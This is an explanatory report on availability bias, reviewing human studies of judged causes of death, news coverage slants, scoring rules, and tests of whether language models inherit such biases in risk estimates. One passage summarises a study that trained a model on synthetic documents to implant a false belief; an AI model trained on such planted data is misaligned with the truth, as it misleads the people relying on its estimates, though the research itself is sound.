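# Do Language Models Inherit Availability Bias When They Estimate Unprecedented Catastrophes?

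## What is availability bias, and how is a probability estimate judged?

Availability bias is an error in judging how frequent or probable something is. It arises when people judge by how easily examples come to mind, and the examples that come easily are a poor sample of what actually happens. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave the example of a driver who passes an overturned car and temporarily thinks accidents are more likely. Psychologists have since studied the error mostly by asking people to estimate quantities they could not have counted themselves, such as how many Americans die of asthma each year.

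People now also use language models to estimate the probability of future events, including disasters with few or no precedents. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Journalists and other writers cover some dangers far more heavily than their frequency warrants, and a model learns from what they write. It might therefore overestimate the probability of heavily covered dangers and underestimate that of thinly covered ones. Whether this would count as inheriting a human bias depends on how strong the human bias is, and psychologists agree on this less than their textbooks suggest.

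### The heuristic and the error

A heuristic is a rule of thumb. Tversky and Kahneman define the availability heuristic as estimating a frequency or probability by the ease with which instances or associations come to mind. A person need not recall any instances, since a sense of how easy it would be is enough. The heuristic works reasonably well because frequent things are generally easier to recall than infrequent ones. But fame, vividness and recency also make things easier to recall, and they have little to do with frequency. Availability bias is the error that results when ease of recall doesn't match frequency. Using the heuristic therefore doesn't always lead to an error, and an error such as overestimating tornado deaths can have causes unrelated to recall.

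In one of their 1973 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to search memory for words by their first letter. In another experiment, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of them very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some listeners then wrote down the names they remembered, recalling on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners instead judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. This is good evidence for the availability heuristic, because the names that one group recalled better were the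 ones that the other group thought more numerous.

### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) extended research on availability from lists of names to real dangers. They chose 41 causes of death for which the United States kept yearly statistics, from smallpox (no deaths) to all diseases together (about 1.7 million a year). In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and by what factor. In another, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the experimenters told some that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

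People got the order roughly right but many of the details badly wrong. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students picked stroke as the more common cause of death, and on average they thought accidents were 25 times as frequent. The table gives some of the direct estimates from the group that had been told the figure for motor accidents. They are geometric means, a kind of average that is less affected by a few extreme answers.

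| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

These numbers contain two errors. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the crossover at about 800 deaths a year in this group. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this the primary bias. Their secondary bias appears between causes of similar frequency. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but participants thought tornadoes were more than five times as deadly. Homicide and accidental falls also killed similar numbers, but participants' estimate for homicide was more than three times their estimate for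 falls.

Later studies have found the same flattening many times. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, for example, reports it for avoidable deaths in Britain. But it is weak evidence for availability, because almost any uncertain estimator will produce it. Someone who has only a vague idea of how many people die of botulism, and who cannot guess below zero, will mostly err upwards. For heart disease, the most frequent cause on the list, most of the room for error is downwards. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested for it on German data. If one fits a curve that predicts people's estimates from the true figures, people seem to overestimate rare causes. If one instead predicts the true figures from the estimates, people seem to underestimate rare causes. A real distortion of judgment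 should not change direction when one swaps the axes. Random error therefore explains much of the flattening, though perhaps not all of it, since the two curves were not perfect mirror images. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that availability could explain the flattening, because people may recall about as many instances of a rare cause as of a common one. They also suggested anchoring, the habit of starting at a given number and adjusting too little.

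Random error cannot explain the gap between tornadoes and lightning so easily. Lichtenstein and colleagues measured how far each cause lay above or below the flattened curve, and these leftover errors correlated at 0.91 between the two groups who gave direct estimates, which random errors would not do. The researchers noticed that the most overestimated causes, such as botulism, tornadoes, floods and homicide, were sensational, while most of the underestimated ones, such as asthma, diabetes and stroke, were what they called "quiet killers". The leftover errors also rose with the number of deaths a local newspaper had reported from each cause. Availability is a natural explanation, though the researchers mention others. Students, being young, meet few people who die of strokes, and many people survive asthma, so it may not come to mind as a cause of death.

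The experimenters also explained the likely sources of the bias to a new group and asked them to avoid it, but these people did no better than others who had not been warned.

### Pachur's challenge

Lichtenstein and colleagues judged by eye, without a statistical test, that drama separated the overestimated causes of death from the underestimated ones. Textbooks and popular books nonetheless repeated the claim that people overestimate dramatic deaths because the media overreport them, often as the standard illustration of the availability heuristic. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) re-examined whether the claim holds.

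He screened 816 articles for studies that had used at least half of the 41 causes and had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Besides the 1978 data, he found two studies: the German one by Hertwig and colleagues, with 45 participants giving estimates, and a Swiss one from 2012 with 85. He classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, leaving out two that fitted neither group, and separately had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was. He then ranked the causes from 0 (rarest on the list) to 1 (most frequent) by actual death toll, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Subtracting the actual rank from the estimated rank shows how far people placed a cause above or below its true position.

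Pachur weighed the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model in which drama matters with how well they fit one in which it does not. A value of 1 favours neither model, values above 3 are at least moderate evidence for an effect, and values below one third are at least moderate evidence against one.

Across the three datasets, the Bayes factor was about 2,430 in favour of a media slant towards dramatic causes. For the same slant in people's estimates, it was 8.2 in the 1978 American data, which supports the original observation. But it was 0.22 in both the German and the Swiss data and 0.14 across all three datasets, which is evidence against a slant. On the scale from 0 to 1, the pooled effect of drama on people's rankings was an eighth the size of its effect on the media's. More accurate media coverage does not explain why the German and Swiss estimates differed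 from the American ones, since coverage tracked real death tolls no better in the German data than in the American data, and worse in the Swiss.

In all three datasets, the number of deaths from each cause that people knew of among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur interprets this to mean that people draw on examples that come to mind, but give less weight to those they know only from the news. That is still the availability heuristic in a sense, with a more sensible choice of examples. However, *A social network perspective on social cues for COVID risk perception* reports that researchers had not yet validated this explanation with data on people's actual social surroundings.

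Pachur's challenge should not be pushed too far. His measure uses ranks, so it misses any distortion that leaves the order of the causes unchanged, and he calls it conservative himself. When he added eight more datasets that had estimates but no media data, the combined result leaned towards no effect but was inconclusive (Bayes factors of 0.40 and 0.67, depending on how he measured drama), and the analysis with the drama ratings still showed a small slant. The press summary from the Technical University of Munich's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) therefore goes further than his results support when it says he debunked the old assumption. However, Pachur took his labels partly from passages in which Lichtenstein and colleagues described the causes their own participants over- and underestimated, which makes the effect easier to find in the 1978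 data. The independent ratings avoid that problem and give much the same result for those data, with a Bayes factor of 6.2.

The original claim is therefore only partly right. The media slant is real, and so is the flattening, whatever causes it, but any shared tendency for people to overestimate how often dramatic deaths occur is small. Pachur's result concerns estimates of frequency, and how worried people feel may follow the news more closely. For example, *Apocalypse now or later* (Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori, 2024) connects perceptions of the risk of nuclear war with the coverage and emotional tone of Italian news.

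### What a language model could inherit

A language model writes its answer to a question piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. If someone asks how likely a tornado is to kill anyone in Ohio next year, the model may write "40%". This estimate of the chance of a death need not match the probabilities the model computed for the text. For example, the model can assign a probability close to 100% to "40%" being the next thing to write.

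Probability estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the procedure of getting a probability from a person or a model, including the wording of the question and the format of the answer. In the 1978 study, people given the larger starting figure, 50,000 motor-vehicle deaths, gave higher estimates than those given the smaller one for 34 of the 41 causes of death.

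A language model could inherit availability bias in two ways. It might learn people's mistaken judgments, because people write them down, or it might learn the slant in media coverage directly from the amount of text about each danger. If Pachur is right, people's frequency judgments are not very slanted, while media coverage is. People can also check the news against deaths among their acquaintances, but a model that learns only from text has that kind of information only where people write about their own lives. It is therefore quite possible for a model to show the textbook bias more strongly than people do.

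This report therefore uses "availability-style bias" for the same pattern of error in a language model, whatever its cause. The model's estimates are too high for heavily covered events and too low for thinly covered events with the same true rate. The flattening alone does not count as availability-style bias.

### Base rates, calibration and scores

We need a standard to judge whether an estimate is too high, and the simplest is the base rate, which is how often events of a given class have happened in the past. For example, tornadoes killed about 90 Americans a year when the population was 205 million, so the base rate was about 1 death per 2.3 million people per year.

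People often neglect base rates when they have a vivid description to go on. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman showed participants short personal sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. They told some participants that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities. Their final odds should have differed by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, because their prior odds were 70 to 30 and 30 to 70, and a given sketch should multiply both by the same factor.

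Where the true rate is known, researchers can compare the estimate with it. Hertwig and colleagues did this on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. Their participants were off by 0.49 on average, a factor of about three. For infectious diseases, many of which are very rare, the average error was 0.77, a factor of about six.

Most forecasts concern single events that either happen or do not, so we can judge a forecaster's probabilities across many events by checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 5% to each of 200 events, about ten of them should happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

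Good overall calibration can also hide availability-style bias. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability to each of 100 heavily covered events and 100 thinly covered ones, and that 2 of the heavily covered and 8 of the thinly covered events happen. In total, 10 of the 200 events happen, or 5%, so the model looks well calibrated. But its estimate for the heavily covered events is more than double the rate at which they happened, and its estimate for the thinly covered events is too low. A test for this bias therefore has to separate events by how much coverage they get.

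The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The overall score for a set of forecasts is their average score.

Forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability they believe, which makes this a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating zero gives 0.20. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* but states *p* has an expected score (*p* − *q*)² higher than if they had stated *q*.

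The log score is also proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With a forecast of 20%, the penalty is 0.22 if the event does not happen and 1.61 if it does. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. If one forecaster gives 1% to an event that then happens and another gives it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, so the two look almost equally bad, but their log penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. For a forecast of exactly zero, the penalty is infinite if the event occurs. When the probabilities are very small, a great many forecasts are needed to distinguish good ones from bad with either score.

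### Rare events and events without precedent

All of this works, at least in principle, for rare events such as death by tornado, which have a low but measurable rate. An unprecedented catastrophe is a disaster of a kind or scale that has never occurred, such as a nuclear war that kills most of humanity. It has no observed frequency, so an estimate of its probability can't be checked against a base rate of its own.

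A century without a given disaster is fair evidence against yearly chances much above 3%. If the chance were 3% every year and the years were independent, the probability of getting through a century without the disaster would be about 5%. But a clean century hardly helps distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one in a million, and that is often the range that matters for decisions about catastrophes. We also can't score a forecast of such a disaster in the usual way, because we never get a long run of similar cases.

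Tversky and Kahneman speculated, without an experiment to support it, that when people have no instances of an event to recall, they make up scenarios that lead from the present to the event and judge its likelihood by how easily a plausible one comes to mind. This could push estimates either way. A film about an accidental nuclear war can make one seem more likely. If no scenario comes to mind, people may treat the event as practically impossible. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains seemed to take the floods they had recently lived through as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about.

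Lichtenstein and colleagues ended their paper with hazards that lacked good statistics, such as recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste disposal. They suspected that the biases they had found with ordinary causes of death would also affect estimates for these hazards, and might even be stronger. They could not check this because there were no true frequencies to compare the estimates against.

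## How could the slant of written text end up in a model's probabilities?

Newspapers write far more about some causes of death than others, and for ordinary causes we can measure the difference. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) looks at the twelve leading causes of death among Americans in 2023, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which get a lot of media attention. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of all deaths. The study compares each cause's share of the deaths with its share of that year's coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News.

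The accompanying methods note, also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), explains how deaths and articles were counted. The death counts came mostly from official records, and the articles came from Media Cloud, a searchable news database. An article counted only if it used the relevant words more than once, which removed most passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary. The table gives figures for the New York Times. The figure for homicide coverage was calculated from its ratio, and the figure for terrorism coverage comes from a summary in the Catalan newspaper Ara, *What do we die of?* (2025).

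| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of coverage | Coverage share ÷ death share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | under 1% | about 40% | 43 |
| Terrorism | under 0.001% | 18% | 18,240 |

The terrorism ratio is the least reliable number here because it rests on 16 deaths and seems to use a death share rounded up to 0.001%. Without the rounding, the ratio would be above 26,000. But the search also included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, which have nothing to do with American deaths. The homicide search used words such as "assault" and "shooting", so it must have included some nonfatal crimes. No plausible correction would remove such a wide gap between coverage and deaths. The three outlets differed little from each other, and when Acisu repeated the count on more than 200 American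 news sources, the shares were similar, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism.

The slant is also old, and it appears in films as well as news. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) cites a study of two American newspapers from 1975. The papers underreported every form of disease and overreported violent and catastrophic deaths. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares deaths in films with the ten leading causes of death in the United States, and finds that films strongly overrepresent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents.

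In language research, reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. It arises largely because people don't bother to state what everyone knows. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely to occur in text than "people breathe". Our World in Data similarly explains that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so another day of these deaths isn't newsworthy.

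### From deaths to mentions

The number of times a cause of death appears in the news equals the number of deaths from it, *D*, multiplied by the average coverage per death, *c*. Suppose someone knows nothing but the news and assumes that a cause with twice the mentions kills twice as many people. For any two causes, the ratio of mentions is

(*D*₁ × *c*₁) / (*D*₂ × *c*₂) = (*D*₁ / *D*₂) × (*c*₁ / *c*₂).

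The first factor on the right is the true ratio of deaths. The second is the reader's error, which depends only on how much coverage each death gets.

For homicide and heart disease, the figures in the table give an error of 43 ÷ (2.8/29), or about 445. Heart disease kills roughly 30 times as many Americans as homicide, but the New York Times covers homicide about 15 times as much. A reader who judged by mentions would conclude that homicide kills about 15 times as many people as heart disease. For cancer and heart disease the error is only about 1.6, because the Times gives both much less coverage than their share of deaths.

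A language model has other information to draw on, so its estimate is unlikely to be off by a factor of 445. But even slight reliance on mentions can cause a sizeable error. Suppose a model's estimate is a weighted geometric average of the true ratio and the ratio of mentions. If mentions get half the weight, the estimate is off by a factor of about 21, the square root of 445. With a tenth of the weight, it is still off by a factor of 1.8. The people who gave direct estimates in Lichtenstein and colleagues' 1978 study misjudged this pair by a factor of about 13, partly because of the general flattening.

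### What training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The training procedure penalises each prediction with the log score and adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. Because the log score is proper, the model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation follows in the text.

Suppose 100 passages begin the same way, and 80 go on to report a shooting and 20 a stroke. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 80% and 20% gets an average penalty of 0.50. A model that assigns them 20% and 80%, reflecting the fact that strokes kill more people, gets 1.33. Training would push the second model towards the first. The resulting probabilities are well calibrated to what people write, but training doesn't check them against how often the events happen.

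The slant in a model's probabilities doesn't by itself make its risk estimates wrong. When someone asks what share of American deaths are homicides, the model is continuing a question about statistics rather than a crime report, and writers who answer such questions usually look the number up. Availability-style bias arises only if the model lacks a suitable figure, or fails to use it, and the amount of text about a danger influences the answer instead.

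*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of a step like this. It counts how often each entity *k* appears in the training text, and how often each task *t* appears with that entity. Dividing by the totals gives a prior, π(*k*, *t*) = π(*k*) × π(*t* | *k*), which is the model's starting preference when it answers a question. When the model chooses between two entities, this prior can favour the more frequent one even though the information in the question favours the other. For example, a model could name a widely covered disease when the details in the question point to a little-covered one. The account deals with choices between candidates, however, and would need some extension to cover numerical probabilities.

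Experiments suggest that training text can shift a model's estimates of related quantities. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 documents consistent with a false claim, for instance that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then asked for rough calculations that depended only indirectly on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The trained models often gave answers consistent with the claim. Training on a false law of gravity also changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well, and the models often stopped affirming them under scrutiny.

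This shows that training text can change a model's estimates, but the documents in the experiment were false. Crime reporting can mislead even when every report is accurate, because the reports together give a wrong impression of how common murder is. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to train a model on thousands of additional true murder reports and see whether its estimate of the murder rate went up. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the more frequent claim or the one from sources that look trustworthy. Those two tendencies would push the estimate in opposite directions, since news reports of murder are more numerous but official statistics look more trustworthy.

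After pretraining, developers train models further on examples of good answers, which could in principle remove any slant the models had picked up. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where models' cognitive biases come from. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, trained each on both models' sets of example answers, and measured 32 biases in the resulting versions. Versions that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than versions that shared their example answers. So later training adjusts these biases, but most of the pattern comes from pretraining.

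Later training may also reintroduce the influence of text frequency. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers, to train the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that most of ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. All ten did so when scoring answers to a question about the best thing in the world. After the researchers adjusted for common words being more positive, the effect remained in only two models for that question, but in eight for a question about the worst thing. This suggests that word frequency can affect scores meant to measure something else, though such an effect is far from a bias about disasters.

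### Why a model might escape

The best reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the training text also contains accurate figures. Health agencies publish mortality tables, encyclopedias repeat them, and Our World in Data's article states that homicide's share of news coverage is 43 times its share of deaths. A model that has learned these figures can use them to estimate risk instead of relying on how often its training text mentions crime.

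Newspapers are only part of a model's training text, and developers can change the proportions. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a large collection of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then searched for the mixture that best prepared a small model for particular tests. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best mixture contained much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. A popular filter that selects pages for their educational value shifts the mixture in a similar way. None of these developers were trying to correct the coverage of deaths, but training text with more health and academic writing should contain more base rates.

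Research on the colours of objects gives some evidence on whether models correct for reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana", presumably because writers seldom need to say that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with colour frequencies in text and with language models' predictions. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appeared most often next to the object's name in books was right 43.9% of the time, and the best model tested was right 42.9% of the time. The models' predictions were closer to the skewed frequencies in text than to people's ratings.

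A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model was right for 82.3% of the single-colour objects, and Google's largest PaLM model for 80.8%. Beyond a certain size, the models' answers kept getting closer to human judgments but stopped getting closer to the word counts. Without worked examples, PaLM was right for only 53.0%, so it missed some objects that it got right with them.

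Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what words like "most" imply. People often write "green banana", but they may rarely write that most bananas are green. If models have learned this, the phrase "deaths per year" could similarly cue them to draw on statistics rather than stories. But estimating a probability requires getting a quantity right, not just a single fact like an object's typical colour. A model could know that heart disease kills more people than homicide and still be wrong about how many more.

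Both colour studies used models that are long out of date, and newer work gives less reason to think that making models larger would solve the problem by itself. Kamath and colleagues studied models that handle images as well as text. People who write captions rarely mention where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before and after. In one collection of about two billion captioned images, only about 0.1% of captions actually described spatial relations. On questions that required these skills, openly available models scored 54 points below people on average, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind looked likely to close the gap. Captions written to specific instructions helped. Kamath and colleagues left colours out because they are an easy case. Black shoes and a black horse look much the same colour, so a model can learn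 "black" from one and apply it to the other.

A danger probably resembles the colours if someone has written down its rate, and the missing captions if nobody has. People have recorded the rate for strokes but not for many industrial and technical failures, and more text of the usual kind won't supply those numbers.

### Telling the likely from the unlikely

Estimating a risk requires knowing how likely an event is, as well as whether it could happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova et al., 2022) compared these two kinds of knowledge using pairs of sentences. In some pairs, one event was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher" against "The teacher bought the laptop". In others, both events were possible but one was less likely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny" against "The nanny tutored the boy". For each pair, the researchers checked which sentence a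 model assigned a higher probability as text.

Five models scored the possible event higher than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs. They scored the likely event higher than the unlikely one in only 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for average human ratings. Larger models did better on the likely-unlikely pairs, but even one with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did worse than people. Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias as one obstacle, since how often people report events is a poor guide to how often they happen.

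Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the task harder. They paired an unlikely but possible event whose last word doesn't fit the topic ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") with an impossible one whose last word does ("by the brake"). None of the models tested on these pairs, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, picked the possible event more often than chance. In a separate set of models, performance on the pairs didn't improve with size or further training. Tversky and Kahneman defined availability to include the ease with which associations come to mind, and preferring "brake" because it goes with cars looks a lot like that. More frequent words also had an advantage.

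A model may represent the difference internally even when the probabilities it gives to text don't reflect it, because those probabilities depend on many things besides whether an event could happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded the numbers a model computes internally as it reads pairs of sentences, such as a probable one and an impossible one, and averaged the differences between them. The average gave them a direction they could use to sort new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked at least as well as the sentence probabilities, and sometimes much better, and it held up on deliberately misleading pairs, some from the same source as the parking tickets.

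These studies all test models without the later training that teaches them to answer questions, and today's best models are far more capable. The categories are also coarse. Lepori and colleagues distinguish chilling a drink with ice, with snow and with fire, whereas a risk assessment may depend on whether a disaster's yearly chance is 1% or 0.01%.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If slanted text does affect models' probabilities, the effect should depend on what else has been written about the danger.

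A model with this bias should overestimate vivid dangers that have good records, such as murder and tornadoes. The error should be small when the question matches a published figure, such as the number of murders in the United States last year, because the model can repeat that figure. The error should grow as the question becomes less like any published figure. An example is the chance of a fatal tornado in a particular county next month. A model that does well on national statistics could therefore still have the bias.

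Models are likely to underestimate undramatic dangers. Mortality tables should limit the error for strokes and diabetes, so the worst errors are likely to involve hazards that are both undramatic and poorly recorded. Dangers that nobody has imagined are an extreme case, because there is no text about them. If someone asks a model to list the ways a dam could fail and add up their probabilities, the total will be too low if the list is incomplete, unless the model adds something for what it has left out.

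The formula for mentions doesn't work for unprecedented catastrophes. No war has killed most of humanity, so *D* is zero and coverage per death is undefined, yet people have written a great deal about such wars in novels, warnings and surveys of experts. Without a death count, a model can instead copy the opinions in that writing. Its estimate should then resemble published probabilities, and change with whose writing it was trained on or which parts of that writing the question brings up. The same applies to the risk of human extinction from AI.

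The direction of any error in such estimates is harder to predict. People who think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to write about it than people who never think about it, which should push the estimates up. But many writers dismiss these dangers, and a model could repeat their views just as easily. Fiction makes the direction even harder to predict. The models that Lepori and colleagues studied could separate the possible from the impossible, which might help a model discount stories about dragons but not novels about nuclear war, which could happen. Even an exact match between a model's estimate and published opinion would only suggest where the estimate may have come from, and the estimate could still be wrong.

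### How this differs from ease of recall

A person who judges by availability searches memory for examples while making the judgment. The slant of written text can affect a model's estimate even if the model retrieves no examples, because training has already spread the influence of millions of texts across its parameters.

People's and models' errors could therefore differ in ways an experiment would detect. One horrifying event can affect people's estimates more than a hundred dull reports. Pretraining gives vivid text no special weight, so vividness should affect a model mainly because people write more about vivid things. People might rate a much more gruesome danger as more likely than another, even if both had the same true rate and the same amount of similar text about them. A model trained on that text should rate the two about equally, unless it had also learned people's mistaken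 judgments.

Another difference is that the effect of an overturned car on a passing driver wears off, while what a model absorbed in training stays the same until someone trains it again. For a model, the nearest equivalent to the overturned car is text in the prompt, such as a news story placed before the question. If such a story raises the model's estimate, that shows the model is sensitive to what it has just read, but it isn't evidence that training gave it a slant.

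## What do direct tests of availability effects in language models show?

Researchers usually test a language model for availability bias by asking how likely some outcome is, asking again after describing a recent case of that outcome, and comparing the two answers. The described case stands in for a memory that comes easily to mind. These tests find an effect, though usually a modest one in capable models. It is hard to tell how much of the effect is an error, and none of the tests measures the influence of the model's training text.

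### One recent example

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of this kind. It tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 pairs of questions per bias, all about decisions that managers make. Malberg and colleagues wrote the question templates, and OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details.

Each availability question has two versions. One describes a situation and asks for the probability of an outcome, and the other adds a recent example of that outcome. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints a pair that fits this design. The model has to imagine being a marketing manager and estimate how likely a company's new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The second version adds that another company recently launched a similar line and gained 25% in market share. The model sees each version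 separately and chooses an answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

Malberg and colleagues score each pair of answers by dividing their difference by the larger answer. If the example raises the estimate from 60% to 70%, the score is 10/70, or 0.14. A program that picks answers at random scores zero on average.

GPT-4o's average score for availability was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for anchoring and 0.48 for framing, the tendency to judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. Across all 20 models, availability ranked 17th of the 30 biases, with an average no higher than 0.24. GPT-4o's availability score may not be typical, because models can differ a great deal on a single bias. Scores for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to side with the majority, ranged from 0.01 to 0.80.

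Part of the shift may be justified, because a competitor's success is evidence that such products sell. Suppose a forecaster's background knowledge is equivalent to having seen *n* past launches, of which 60% succeeded. After one more success, the estimate should rise from 0.6 to (0.6*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With *n* = 20, it rises to 0.62, which gives a score of 0.03, and with *n* = 3, it rises to 0.70, which gives a score of 0.14. GPT-4o's average is therefore about right for a forecaster who knows of only three launches. A model that has read a lot of business news should know of more, so it probably overreacted, but nobody can say what the right *n* is. A cleaner test would state how many of 1,000 launches succeeded and then describe one of the successes already included in that count, so that any change in the estimate would be an error.

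The answer format can also hide bias in estimates of rare events. If a model raises its estimate of an outcome's probability from 0.1% to 1% after reading an example, the estimate has increased tenfold. On a scale with steps of ten percentage points, both answers round to zero, so the score shows no bias.

### Risks with well-known statistics

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, used questions that have a better answer and a worse one. They worked with psychologists to write 30 situations that test for availability bias, then turned these into 3,750 prompts and gave them to 45 models. In one situation, a user who has recently heard about a plane crash asks whether to fly somewhere. Google's small model Gemma 2 9B answered that the user should go, because crashes are very unlikely and a story about one doesn't change the statistics.

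The share of answers that did not show the bias ranged from 49% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, to 98% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose sharply with size, from 49% at 1.5 billion parameters to 80% at 7 billion and 98% at 72 billion. The smallest model in the family, with half a billion parameters, scored 65%, but it may not have reasoned better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because irrelevant answers counted as unbiased. More detailed prompts also increased the share of unbiased answers.

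Malberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's size and its overall level of bias. The difference in questions may partly explain the different results. People often repeat that flying is safer than driving, and a larger model is more likely to know and use this fact, but no model can know the correct probability that an invented company's cleaning products will sell. High scores on the plane-crash question therefore reveal little about how well models estimate hazards whose rates few people have written down. The question also only requires the model to know which risk is smaller, so it could answer correctly while overestimating the risk of a crash a hundredfold.

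### Later studies with the same questions

A model in everyday use has often read other messages before it gets a question about risk. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) put Malberg's questions for nine biases to eight models in three ways: alone, after a neutral user message, and after a user message containing biased reasoning. In seven of the eight models, even a neutral message increased the average strength of the measured biases. Compared with neutral messages, biased ones tended to reduce availability scores, and did so more strongly than for most other biases. The researchers suggest that openly biased reasoning triggers cautious behavior that the models learned in later training. Models did not tend to pick up the particular bias that the user had shown.

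These measures of strength ignore the direction of the change, so they count unsteady answers as well as biased ones, and some of what looks like bias may be noise. In Malberg and colleagues' data, the program that answered at random averaged 0.54 on a measure that ignores direction. The eight models in the later study averaged between 0.34 and 0.44 without an earlier message.

*CogBias* adds little on availability. Huang and colleagues reused Malberg's questions on three models but gave no separate result for availability, which they list among the biases their benchmark does not cover. The added information lowered the models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points when averaged over all the biases in the set. This average can't be used to judge any one bias, since different biases should push answers in different directions.

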